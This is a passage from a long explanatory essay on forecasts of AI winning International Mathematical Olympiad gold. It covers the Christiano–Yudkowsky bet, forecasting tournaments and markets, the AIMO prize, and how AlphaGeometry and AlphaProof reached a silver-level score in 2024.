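The commenter who believed programs could already do most IMO geometry, a former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, made the opposite criticism and thought gold was much more likely than a solution to the hardest problem. If the first day has combinatorics, number theory and geometry, in that order, and the second has geometry, algebra and combinatorics, a program that solves both geometry problems scores 14 points. To reach 28, it then needs the easy combinatorics problem and either the number theory or the algebra problem. The commenter gave more than a 50 percent chance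 that AI could solve combinatorics problems in the easy slots by 2024, citing AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that had just reached roughly average human level in programming contests.

The 2015 IMO paper was the commenter's best example. Problem 1 was easy combinatorics, problem 2 was a Diophantine equation, problems 3 and 4 were geometry that a program could solve by calculation, and problem 5 was a functional equation. A specialised system might score 35 points, above the 26 needed for gold, without coming close to solving problem 6. The commenter argued that the two probabilities could be similar only if the bet excluded systems with built-in special-purpose solvers.

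Christiano called this "quite plausible". He agreed that solving the hardest problem was quite a bit harder than winning gold, and that the 2015 paper would have been a good one for a machine. But he thought such a system would still be unable to solve some of the problems on a typical paper. They mainly disagreed about how often easy papers come up and how soon someone would build the specialised solvers, and neither had much data.

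Another reader asked why the hardest problem mattered, since gold seemed more interesting and less dependent on chance. Christiano replied that he felt confident that the hardest and most original problems would be very hard for machines. Solving those problems correlates with winning gold among people, but he expected the correlation to be weak for machines. That is why he had doubled his probability for gold while keeping his probability for the hardest problem at 4 percent.

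Some readers thought both men were too pessimistic. One guessed that most people in deep learning would go even higher than 16 percent, and another chose 30 percent on intuition alone. Christiano said this made him uneasy. He thought most AI academics would take his side, but he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the unusual opinion and his own probability was closer to 50 percent.

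### One bit against an eighth of a bit

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility rather than money. The method compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what actually happened. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and Christiano treated this as exactly 16 percent. If an AI reached gold, the ratio would be

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

in Yudkowsky's favour. If none did, the ratio would be

0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1

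in Christiano's favour. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would, after a gold, give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. Without a gold, Christiano would get about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight.

People often state such ratios in bits, by taking the logarithm to base 2, so that they can add the results of several independent bets. A factor of 2 is one bit, and a factor of 1.1 is about an eighth of a bit. Christiano would need to win eight bets like this to make up for losing one. This is fair to him, because he thought he had a 92 percent chance of winning. Using their own probabilities, Christiano expected to gain about 0.04 bits and Yudkowsky about 0.05.

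Yudkowsky could have raised the stakes by giving a higher probability, and Christiano encouraged him to do so if he believed it. At 32 percent, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if an AI won gold, and Christiano would have gained about 0.44 bits if none did.

One reader objected that a factor of two was far too much, since neither man seemed to have put great effort into the question. The reader would have used a factor of about 1.05 for a gold and 1.005 otherwise, with a larger change for a gold in 2022 than for one in 2025. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the advice about weights into a footnote. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right. He didn't think either of them had "particularly careful views".

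That was a fair description. Yudkowsky had said that he would need to "Look into Things" before saying how far above 16 percent his estimate was, and there is no sign in the exchange that he went through past IMO papers. Christiano did, but he had never worked on theorem proving. The ratio of 2 is a correct score for the two numbers, but it is much too strong as a measure of how much to trust the two men.

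### What Christiano would conclude from a loss

Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his forecasts. He gave a 25 percent chance to transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and said a gold might move this to 40 percent. It might also raise his probability of a "hard" takeoff, the abrupt kind that Yudkowsky expected, from 30 to 50 percent. He would take a loss as a sign that he was generally too confident about what could not happen.

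A move from 25 to 40 percent doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating gold as twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. Given his overall 8 percent chance of gold, that works out to 12.8 percent in the first case and 6.4 percent in the second. If no AI reached gold by 2025, his 25 percent would fall only to about 23.7, because he expected that result either way.

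Alexander, who wrote that he had not followed all the comments connecting the olympiad to the wider debate, advised his readers to "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess" if an AI won. Christiano would have updated further towards Yudkowsky for a gold that included the hardest problems, and by a smaller amount for a gold without them. A bronze or silver would not have moved him at all, and he thought Yudkowsky should get no credit for one unless Yudkowsky had made a separate prediction about it first.

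## 2022 and 2023: a forecasting tournament, public bets and a prize

Christiano and Yudkowsky had no past AI scores at the olympiad to extrapolate from, but by mid-2022 forecasters could check some predictions about easier mathematics. MATH is a collection of high-school contest problems, each with a short final answer that a program can check. In August 2021, the best AI system solved 6.9 percent of them.

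### An early warning from MATH

That month Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released MATH, opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters had to predict the best score any system would reach on MATH by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The contest also covered three other benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and two tests of image and video recognition. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes.

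The forecasters expected 12.7 percent on MATH in June 2022 and a little over 50 percent in June 2025. Steinhardt thought these forecasts were aggressive. Alexander Wei, one of his doctoral students, predicted 30 percent by July 2025. In 2025, Wei, by then at OpenAI, recalled that he had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Google's Minerva scored 50.3 percent in a result published on June 30, 2022, the day the first forecasts fell due, passing Wei's figure three years early. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) reported that the score lay in the far tail of the crowd's probability distribution. The forecasters had also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57.1 percent when the actual score was 68, and to a lesser extent on video recognition. They had slightly overestimated progress on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image recognition survives deliberate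 attempts to fool it.

The timing of Minerva's release makes the MATH result harder to interpret. The previous record was still about 7 percent, so the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high if the contest had closed a day earlier. The forecasters' clearer mistake was giving almost no probability to a sudden jump.

Part of the blame may lie with Hypermind's interface, which limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Steinhardt doubted that this explained much, because a group called Samotsvety, which he had paid about $2,500 for a forecast without such limits, had given only about a 25 percent chance of a score above 50.3 percent by 2026. Eli Lifland, who had entered the Hypermind contest, commented that even with a better interface, he would very likely have given at most a 5 percent chance to a score as high as the actual one. Another reader thought that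 forecasters should have looked at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. Scores on LAMBADA, a language test, went from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year.

Another reader was surprised that Metaculus's date for IMO gold had hardly moved after Minerva. Leaving it alone was reasonable in one respect, since the olympiad requires proofs and not just the correct answers needed for MATH. But Minerva had shown that AI performance on MATH could improve by 43 percentage points in one step, which should have made forecasters less willing to make very confident predictions about AI mathematics.

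### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the largest forecasting study to ask about the olympiad, ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was linked to particular beliefs about long-term dangers.

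In the tournament described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, teams competed for money prizes, which gave participants a reason to be accurate and to share what they knew.

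In one question, participants forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the IMO. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent probability to the gold-level performance that came in July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6 percent. The experts' figure is close to the 8 percent that both Christiano and the Metaculus crowd had given about a year earlier. By October 2022, however, one of the four contests those earlier forecasts covered had passed without an AI gold. If the tournament figures cover every year up to 2025, the experts gave the three remaining contests an average of almost 3 percentage points each and the superforecasters less than 1, compared with the Metaculus crowd's average of 2 over four contests.

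In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt examined the participants' forecasts for MATH in 2024. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was a score of 55 percent, although Minerva reached 50.3 percent at about the time they were submitting their answers. The AI experts' forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt suggested that the experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time, and that some superforecasters may have run out of time to update.

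The superforecasters had raised their MATH forecasts by the final stage. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress!" On the larger questions, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of debate, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Participants apparently found a published score more persuasive than each other's reasoning, and in 2022 no comparable score existed for the olympiad.

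By June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6 percent, set by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, slightly below his median. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so he compared its 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. The Metaculus crowd gave about a 25 percent chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and about a 15 percent chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. Both chances should have been near 5 percent if the two groups had left enough room for surprises. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts, the superforecasters and Hypermind.

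His readers also argued about whether scores achieved with code should count. One pointed out that GPT-4 had already reached 84.3 percent by writing and running code. The reply was that the benchmark's designers had assumed no calculator, because many of the harder problems have only about a thousand possible answers and a short script can try them all. This trick helps less with Olympiad proofs, although Christiano had expected brute force to help with some of them.

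### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared these answers with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks. QuALITY, in the third row, tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
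|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the 2025 IMO | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups found the olympiad result the most surprising of the four. The experts did better on all four, but these successes are not independent, because every outcome depended heavily on how fast language models improved. Anyone who underestimated that would probably have been wrong about all of them. The headline verdict of *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), "They were all wrong", is fair for the olympiad but too harsh for the experts on QuALITY, where they gave the outcome close to an even chance.

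Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the middle participant and one at the 57th percentile if scores follow a bell curve.

On the climate questions, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The table alone is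 therefore weak evidence that experts are better forecasters in general.

The participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributed this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method but not that it beat the trend method. Neither method would have helped much with the olympiad, because assuming no change meant predicting no gold and there was no series of scores to extend.

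Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. Someone who had given gold a higher probability was therefore not much more credible on whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100.

### A market on Christiano and Yudkowsky

While the tournament's forecasts stayed fixed after October 2022, traders on Manifold could keep revising theirs. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was a play-money market based on the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, with Christiano's public statement of it as the description. An update limited the market to the 2023, 2024 and 2025 contests. Some of the earliest comments linked to Steinhardt's report on MATH and to a post from Meta about theorem proving, so traders were looking at much the same kinds of evidence as the tournament's participants.

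The market settles as "Yes" if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. The market's creator therefore does not have to judge proofs, but "Yes" is somewhat more likely than if both men had to agree. Their forecasts were not exactly the same, because Yudkowsky's ran to the end of 2025 and Christiano's covered only an AI built before the contest it attempted. If a company solved the July 2025 paper in November, Yudkowsky could claim success while Christiano thought the prediction had failed. Christiano accepted that the market would then probably settle as "Yes".

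He estimated in 2025 that he would have given 10 percent instead of 8 if developers had been allowed to attempt the 2025 paper until the end of that year. His probability would have been much higher if they had been allowed to attempt any past paper at any time.

In the same 2025 comment, he said he would accept prose or formal proofs but give no partial credit. The developers had to choose their software and settings before seeing the problems, and they could not run a hundred full-length attempts and report only the best. They could divide their computing power among a hundred approaches during one attempt, as long as an automatic rule chose the final answer. If a hundred companies each made an attempt, one success would be enough.

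His rule on time shows how much a short phrase such as "under contest conditions" leaves open. Suppose an AI solves problem 4 almost instantly, solves problem 5 after two hours and fails on problem 6, and the company doesn't say how long it spent on the failure. Christiano would assume that the AI divided the remaining time equally, giving each of the two problems

4.5 / 2 = 2.25 hours.

Two hours is within that limit, so problem 5 would count. If it had taken three hours, he would treat it as unsolved, unless the system had its own rule for dividing the time.

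### Five hundred dollars and the problem of memory

In 2023 a forum user named Kelvin bet Michael Vassar $500 that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026. They arranged the bet on Twitter, with terms similar to those of the Metaculus question but without its open-source rule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute over the outcome.

In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Kelvin said that he wanted sceptics to commit themselves in advance so that they would notice if they were wrong. He was confident because he thought existing search methods were poor and left plenty of room for improvement. As he saw it, AI systems wrote out a chain of reasoning steps, checked whether it solved the problem and, if it didn't, started again from scratch, without saving partial results or trying smaller problems first. This description was too sweeping, since GPT-f had kept a queue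 of unfinished goals in 2020, but it fitted chatbots that wrote prose.

Kelvin also said that if he lost, he would conclude that search was much harder in mathematics than in Go, that superintelligence was further away, and that better search mattered more than bigger models. A commenter disputed the last conclusion and thought that if models could not reason well enough for the olympiad, it was more likely that they needed to be bigger.

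Most of the argument was about whether a win would mean anything. One reader expected the winning model to have seen the olympiad's questions, or extremely similar ones, during training, and gave a 30 to 35 percent chance of gold by 2026 for an AI that had *not* trained on earlier contest problems. Kelvin pointed out that under the Metaculus rules only the most recent exam counts, and said practising on older exams was fair because every contestant does it.

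The rule on recent papers doesn't exclude problems that closely resemble old ones, though. Another commenter pointed out that national olympiads have produced far more problems than even a studious contestant can read. The commenter guessed that someone who had read them all would find at least a couple of problems on a new paper familiar enough to solve without much creativity. Two full solutions would give 14 points, 10 short of the gold cutoff even in 2021. The commenter agreed that this was not enough alone, but thought it could be combined with special programs for common types of problem.

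Kelvin had reached the last stage of selection for the Brazilian team and knew gold medalists who, he expected, had read dozens of olympiad books. He granted that they often recognised one or two problems but suspected that even these took a lot of reasoning. To settle how much a large memory helped, he proposed a competition to find the earlier problems most similar to those on the latest olympiad paper.

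A former member of the South Korean team raised a different doubt, pointing out that Olympiad solutions fit on about a page and that contestants know a solution exists, whereas a researcher may spend years trying to prove something false. Another reader thought that not knowing whether a statement is true would matter less for a machine, which can try to prove and disprove it at the same time.

Christiano joined the discussion and took the olympiad more seriously as a sign of general ability. He estimated that the hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times longer than olympiad problems, which take 100 to 1,000 times longer than the questions machines could then answer. He said he would be surprised if 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, with suitable training data, were not enough to get from IMO gold to AI that transforms research. If AI won gold in 2023, he would expect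 transformative AI "well before 2030". Others replied that mathematics might be unusually easy for AI, because proof checkers let a system learn from its own attempts, and that the winning system could be as specialized as a Go-playing program.

One commenter tried to extrapolate from a similar scale, on which school mathematics has difficulty 1 and the olympiad 100. They rated GPT-3 at 1 and GPT-4 at 10, which suggested that GPT-5 would reach the olympiad. They found this conclusion uncomfortable and looked for a reason to doubt it, suggesting that people write down much less of the reasoning needed at the higher level.

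### A $10 million prize

The largest sum so far came from XTX Markets, a London trading firm, which launched the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) on November 27, 2023. According to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, $5 million of the $10 million fund would go to the first publicly shared model to perform at gold-medal standard in an AIMO-approved competition. Up to $5 million more would reward progress toward that standard. The first competitions would open in early 2024, and the organisers planned to present the results at the IMO in Bath, England, that July.

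The advisory committee included Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, both winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. According to Opdyke's *Loh Appointed to Advisory Committee of $10M AIMO Prize*, it also included Po-Shen Loh, a Carnegie Mellon professor who teaches problem-solving through contests. The prize was formally independent of the IMO and the IMO Grand Challenge.

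The AIMO Prize's format was almost the opposite of the Grand Challenge's, which was all in Lean. The prize's *About the Prize* requires a model to take each problem in the same form as students receive it and return a solution that people can read. A team could still use Lean internally, but its system would have to translate the problem into Lean and the proof back into prose. The only 2019 condition the prize kept was openness, in a weaker form, because teams had to share their work by the time they received the money rather than before the contest began.

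The prize showed that a sponsor and several leading mathematicians considered gold a realistic goal, but it gave little indication of when they expected an AI to win it. The size of the prize can't be read as betting odds, because a sponsor who wants to encourage a result is happy to pay for it. The progress prizes suggest that the organisers were prepared for a wait.

The prize money could also affect when an AI first won gold. Christiano had thought gold by 2025 unlikely partly because few people were investing in theorem proving, and $5 million was a strong incentive for a university group or a small company. It was a much weaker incentive for a large laboratory, which would have to share its model publicly to collect. The prize was therefore more likely to speed up the first gold by an open system than the first by any system.

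Two days after the prize's launch, Metaculus opened the question *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), with options for 2025, 2026, 2027, and 2028 or later.

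## 2024: how AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached a silver-level score

Seven weeks after XTX Markets launched its prize, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry, a program for olympiad geometry. In July 2024, an improved version, AlphaGeometry 2, and a second system, AlphaProof, together scored 28 points on that year's IMO paper, one point below the gold cutoff. Like OpenAI's GPT-f in 2020, both systems combine a language model, which makes suggestions, with a program that follows strict logical rules.

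### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry alternates between two components. The first is a symbolic engine, which starts from the facts given in a problem and deduces new ones until it reaches the goal or gets stuck. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave this engine geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" and some algebra. For example, if four lengths satisfy a/b = b/c and d/c = a/d, then b² = ac = d², so b = d. The engine takes logarithms to turn such ratios into linear equations, then solves them together.

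The second component is a small language model, which adds a point to the diagram when the engine is stuck. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine cannot do this from the three corners alone, so the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Now the triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so the engine can deduce that their angles match.

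Mathematicians call such an addition an auxiliary construction. Like the 4 + 1 in GPT-f's proof that 3 + 2 = 5, D appears nowhere in the problem and has to be chosen from infinitely many possibilities. AlphaGeometry searched for at most 16 rounds, keeping the 512 most promising sequences of constructions in each round.

Hardly any machine-readable geometry proofs existed, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. Their program sampled nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, and the engine deduced everything it could from each. For every conclusion, the program traced which points the proof used. One diagram might have a triangle ABC, the feet D and E of the altitudes from B and C, and the point H where those altitudes meet. The engine deduces that AH is perpendicular to BC. Stating this theorem requires only A, B, C and H, but the proof also uses D and E, so D and E become points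 the solver has to add in the training example.

Removing duplicates left 100 million theorems with proofs, and 9 million of the proofs needed extra points added to the diagram. The language model trained on the whole collection and then again on those 9 million.

The test set was 30 IMO problems from 2000 onward, chosen because AlphaGeometry's notation could express them. The notation could not express about a quarter of the IMO's ordinary geometry problems. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30, while its engine alone solved 14. GPT-4 solved none when asked for complete proofs in prose.

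Other researchers soon found that a program could do nearly as well without a language model. According to Trinh and colleagues, the best earlier result was 10 problems, using Wu's method, which turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) solved 21 by combining this method with a deduction engine, and 27 by combining it with AlphaGeometry. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a program that added points at random solved 25, the same number as AlphaGeometry, and one that chose them by rules of thumb solved 28.

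The random program's score doesn't prove that AlphaGeometry's language model was useless, since a stronger engine can make up for worse suggestions. But these results partly support the former contest juror who thought in 2022 that programs could already solve most IMO geometry, because the 21 problems that Sinha and colleagues solved without a language model are about half of all the IMO's geometry problems since 2000.

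### AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaGeometry 2 uses the same loop. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, extended the notation to cover moving points and equations that add several angles or lengths. The extended notation could express 88 percent of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66 percent. The 2024 problem needed the extension because it asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180 degrees.

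They also made the engine more than 300 times faster and enabled it to use another kind of argument. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to start with X′, a point where line a meets the circle, and prove that X′ lies on b. Then X′ is on both lines, so it must be the same point as X. The old engine couldn't use this argument because it couldn't handle two names for one point.

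The training set grew to about 300 million theorems, and half of the proofs needed extra points, up from 9 percent. Several language models, built on Google's general model Gemini, now searched in parallel. Whenever the engine proved a fact about the original diagram in one search, it saved that fact for the other searches.

The table compares the systems with human medalists, whose partial marks count as fractions of a problem. The larger set contains all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, with some split in two to make 50.

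| Solver | Solved out of 30 | Solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone | 15 | 16 |
| Average silver medalist | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| Average gold medalist | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | 42 |

On the full set of 50 problems, the old system scored well below the average silver medalist. Its 25 out of 30 on the smaller set looked close to gold standard mostly because that set left out problems it couldn't express. AlphaGeometry 2 failed on eight of the 50. Its notation could not express six of them, and the other two, the last problems of 2018 and 2023, involve advanced techniques that its engine lacked. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later system that solved both, and 44 of the 50 in total, after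 training on only 13,000 examples.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean and can attempt any problem stated in Lean. DeepMind outlined it in July 2024 and published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

In this version of the game, the position is the set of goals, or statements still to be proved. A move is a tactic, a Lean command that proves the current goal or replaces it with new ones. The "omega" in the earlier proof about even numbers is an example. AlphaProof wins if Lean accepts the finished proof.

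A neural network generates tactics and guides a tree search, which explores the consequences of several tactics and spends more time on the promising ones. Some tactics split a goal into parts. Induction, for example, requires proving that a statement holds for the first number and that it carries over from each number to the next. Every part must be proved, so the search scores such a position by its hardest part, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by team member Julian Schrittwieser.

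The network first learned from Lean's existing library, but this was far too small to make it good at olympiad problems. The team trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. This model started with about a million problems and, according to Nature Asia (2025), produced 80 million Lean statements. By comparison, OpenAI's team had translated 327 exercises by hand for its 2022 prover.

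Many of the automatic translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them. For example, a translation might leave out the word "positive" from the problem of proving that x + 1/x is at least 2 for every positive x. The new statement is false, since x = −1 gives −2, and AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, said in *DeepMind's latest* that there were many ways to "capitalize on approximate translations".

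AlphaProof then trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for success. It tried to prove or disprove each statement, and the network trained on every proof that Lean accepted, which helped it solve harder problems. OpenAI's 2022 prover had improved in much the same way. In Wieser (2024), *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion on the Lean forum, a participant quoted Stanislas Polu, who had worked on OpenAI's prover, as saying he had never convinced himself that AlphaZero's tree search worked better than simply sampling proofs and retraining on the successful ones.

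During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of the problem it was working on and trained on its proofs of them. Rute (2024) reported examples that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave in a podcast, such as trying to prove a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. The network could learn from a proof of an easier version what kind of steps might work on the full problem.

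Problems that ask for an answer needed one more step. Problem 1 of the 2024 paper asks for every real number α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + ... + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Gemini proposed many possible answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each of them. "All integers" fails quickly, because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. The correct answer is the even integers.

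This step caused some confusion when DeepMind published the proofs. AlphaProof had to find its own answers, but a commenter on *AI achieves silver medal standard* objected that the Lean statement of problem 6 already contained the answer, 2, although finding it was part of the problem. Kevin Buzzard, the Grand Challenge committee member, wrote on the Lean forum that he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if AlphaProof had been given the answers.

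### The result and the conditions

Google DeepMind announced the result on July 25, 2024, in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*. The ratings in the table are from Evan Chen's MOHS scale.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | Solved by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 5 | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | 25 | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 45 | Neither system | 0 |
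| 4 | Geometry | 10 | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | 35 | Neither system | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | 40 | AlphaProof | 7 |
| Total | | | | 28 |

Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the IMO's rules. Both had won IMO gold, and Myers chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. A score of 28 was at the top of the silver range.

The systems worked under easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into Lean and AlphaGeometry's notation by hand beforehand, and the systems had much more time. The students had nine hours for the whole exam. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving it, but AlphaProof took up to three days on other problems. Gowers wrote that human competitors would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time, according to Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's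 Math Olympiad* (2024). He added that the result was still well beyond what automatic provers could do before, and that the times would probably come down.

Translating the problems by hand seems a smaller concession than allowing extra time. The systems still had to find both the answers and the proofs, and the IMO Grand Challenge had also planned to supply its problems in Lean. But AlphaProof's slower solutions would have exceeded the challenge's time limit.

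Problem 4 involves the midpoints of two sides of a triangle ABC and the point I where its angle bisectors meet. These are usually hard to use together, and Chervonyi and colleagues would expect most contestants to calculate with trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 instead added a point E on line BI that makes angle AEB a right angle, which created enough pairs of similar triangles for its symbolic engine to finish the proof.

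Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The only pair is a = b = 1, and the main idea is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1. A standard theorem gives arbitrarily large n for which aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1. For the exponent just below such an n, ab + 1 divides both

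aⁿ⁻¹ + b and bⁿ⁻¹ + a,

because multiplying the first by a gives aⁿ + ab, whose remainder is that of 1 + ab, or zero, and the second works the same way. So ab + 1 divides the common divisor. Since this divisor is the same for all large exponents, ab + 1 must also divide aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, which leave the same remainders as 1 + b and 1 + a. But ab + 1 can divide both b + 1 and a + 1 only if a = b = 1.

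AlphaProof used the same idea, but its Lean code was strange. The mathematician Floris van Doorn pointed out on the forum that it began with a proof by induction on the number 12, which it wrote as "(10)+2". The first case contained all the substantial steps of the proof, and the other case was trivial. Van Doorn thought a student who wrote this would probably still get full marks.

### The two combinatorics problems

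In Problem 5, a snail called Turbo has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. There is one hidden monster in every row except the first and last, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he starts a new attempt from the top, but he remembers where the monster was. Contestants have to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can get across.

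The answer is only three attempts. On his first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he meets its monster. If the monster isn't at the edge, he can go down to the third row on either side of it, then step underneath it and continue down that column, which has no other monsters. The single monster in the third row can't block both routes, so one of the next two attempts succeeds. A monster at the edge requires a longer argument.

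People can follow this without advanced mathematics, but it is awkward to state in Lean. A strategy has to be a function that takes everything Turbo has learned so far and returns his next path. Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics, reported in *AlphaProof and the IMO* that DeepMind's team needed more than a day just to state the problem. AlphaProof then made no progress on it. Burnham suggested AlphaProof may never have tried the right answer, since Gemini proposed only about a hundred candidates. When he asked o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, for 300 likely answers, the correct one wasn't among them.

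Problem 3 starts with any finite list of positive whole numbers. Each new term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far, so a list that starts with 3 continues

3, 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, ...

Contestants had to prove that the terms in odd positions, the terms in even positions, or both eventually form a pattern that repeats forever. Burnham noted that every solution he had seen used some invented way of keeping track of the sequence, usually a diagram.

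According to Hubert, the team thought AlphaProof might be close to an intermediate result worth one point on problem 3, so they let it run for an extra day, but it didn't succeed. The point would have brought the total to 29, the gold cutoff.

### Was problem 6 a breakthrough?

Problem 6 was the most impressive success, because only five contestants solved it. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives the statement. A function f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers is "aquaesulian" if, for all x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

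f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for one such function. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x shows that two values are possible, since the sum is 0 when r = 0 and −2 when r = 1/2. Proving that there can never be three is harder.

A human solution usually starts by proving general facts about f. If x = y, both equations become f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x). From this, a contestant can prove that f never takes the same value twice and then that f(0) = 0. Setting x = −f(y) then gives f(−f(y)) = −y in both cases, so f takes every rational value. Much of the proof still remains, and the "or" in the definition keeps creating new cases to check.

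AlphaProof did not prove any general facts of this kind, as far as Burnham could tell. It repeatedly applied the two equations to particular values and worked through the many resulting cases. He called this about as low a "low road" as a solution could take. Epoch AI found that none of the seven solutions in the IMO's guide for markers looks like AlphaProof's.

Burnham's explanation was that AlphaProof's training rewarded it only for finishing a proof. If long case-by-case proofs are easier to find, the training does not push it toward other kinds. Kevin Lacker, another forum participant, compared this to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which would make pointless moves when already winning because a win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty.

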